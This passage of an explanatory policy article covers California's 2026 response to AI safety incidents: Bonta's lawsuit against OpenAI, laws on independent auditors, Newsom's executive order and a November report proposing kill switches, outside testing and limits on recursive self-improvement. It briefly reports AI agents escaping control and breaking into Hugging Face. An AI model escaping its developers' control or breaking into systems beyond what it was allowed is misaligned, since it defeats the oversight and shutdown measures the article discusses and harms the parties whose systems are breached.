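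In the suit, Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", Scripps News reported. Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine that lets governments sue over conduct that endangers a community, so Bonta did not need a frontier AI law to make that claim. This partly supports Wiener's 2024 argument that developers already faced lawsuits over careless conduct. It also illustrates why Wiener wanted more than lawsuits, since Bonta sued months after the attack.

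In September Newsom signed two laws on independent checks. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to use these organizations or auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the break-in may have helped them pass but was not the reason they were introduced.

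Newsom then raised the possibility of making such checks compulsory. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to publish application rules for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and set a December 2027 deadline for its other audit work. It also asked the agency whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective:

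1. placing verification organisations inside large developers' labs to conduct periodic audits;
2. having outsiders verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include the recent losses of control.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called this a "change of tune" because the kill switch and outside checks resembled parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order did not impose these measures, but gave the agency until 16 November to report.

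The administration published the 85-page report on 18 November. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. In the summary, the Governor of California endorses versions of the order's main ideas and adds one that the order had not mentioned, a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

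| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes a protocol; courts judge reasonable care | Developer writes its own framework | State sets a baseline for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it; state must go to court | No requirement | Developer must be able to do it; state can order it in an emergency |
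| Incident reports | When the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Mostly after death, injury or catastrophe | More kinds of incident |
| Self-improving AI | No specific limit | No specific limit | State can cap its development and use |

Newsom's administration now says it wants a stronger law than the one he vetoed. But he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor may be the one to sign it. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation. The article drew on a release from Newsom's office, so the praise it includes for the plan doesn't show how opponents reacted. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

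On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. He planned to issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed.

### How much the belief had mattered

Newsom's change of position is the best sign that weak evidence of risk had really held him back. In 2024 he asked for rules based on demonstrated risks. He later cited the 2026 incidents in his executive order and asked about the kinds of duty he had rejected. If he had used weak evidence only as an excuse, he could have kept defending SB 53, as his office did at first.

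But the politics had changed along with the evidence. Kuang described growing public alarm and noted that Newsom was a likely presidential contender. Several industry leaders had also endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development, so Newsom was less likely than in 2024 to lose industry support by backing strict rules. Proposing a law is also easier than signing one, especially for a governor about to leave office. His reversal could therefore reflect sincere concern about evidence, political calculation, or both.

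The incident had less effect on the other objections. It involved a large company testing its own models, so it did not ease the worry about startups or show how a developer could control open weights after releasing them. If anything, a state power to order shutdowns would revive the dispute about open models, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. But the incident somewhat strengthened the case for starting with the largest developers, since the models that broke out were theirs.

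OpenAI and Newsom's administration now agree that developers should report more of these events. Requiring them to do so would fix SB 53's disclosure rule but would not settle the older dispute over who decides whether a developer has been careful enough. The November recommendations would give much of that decision to the state, but OpenAI's August request would not. As of early December 2026, neither proposal was law, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident had not changed since the agents broke into Hugging Face.
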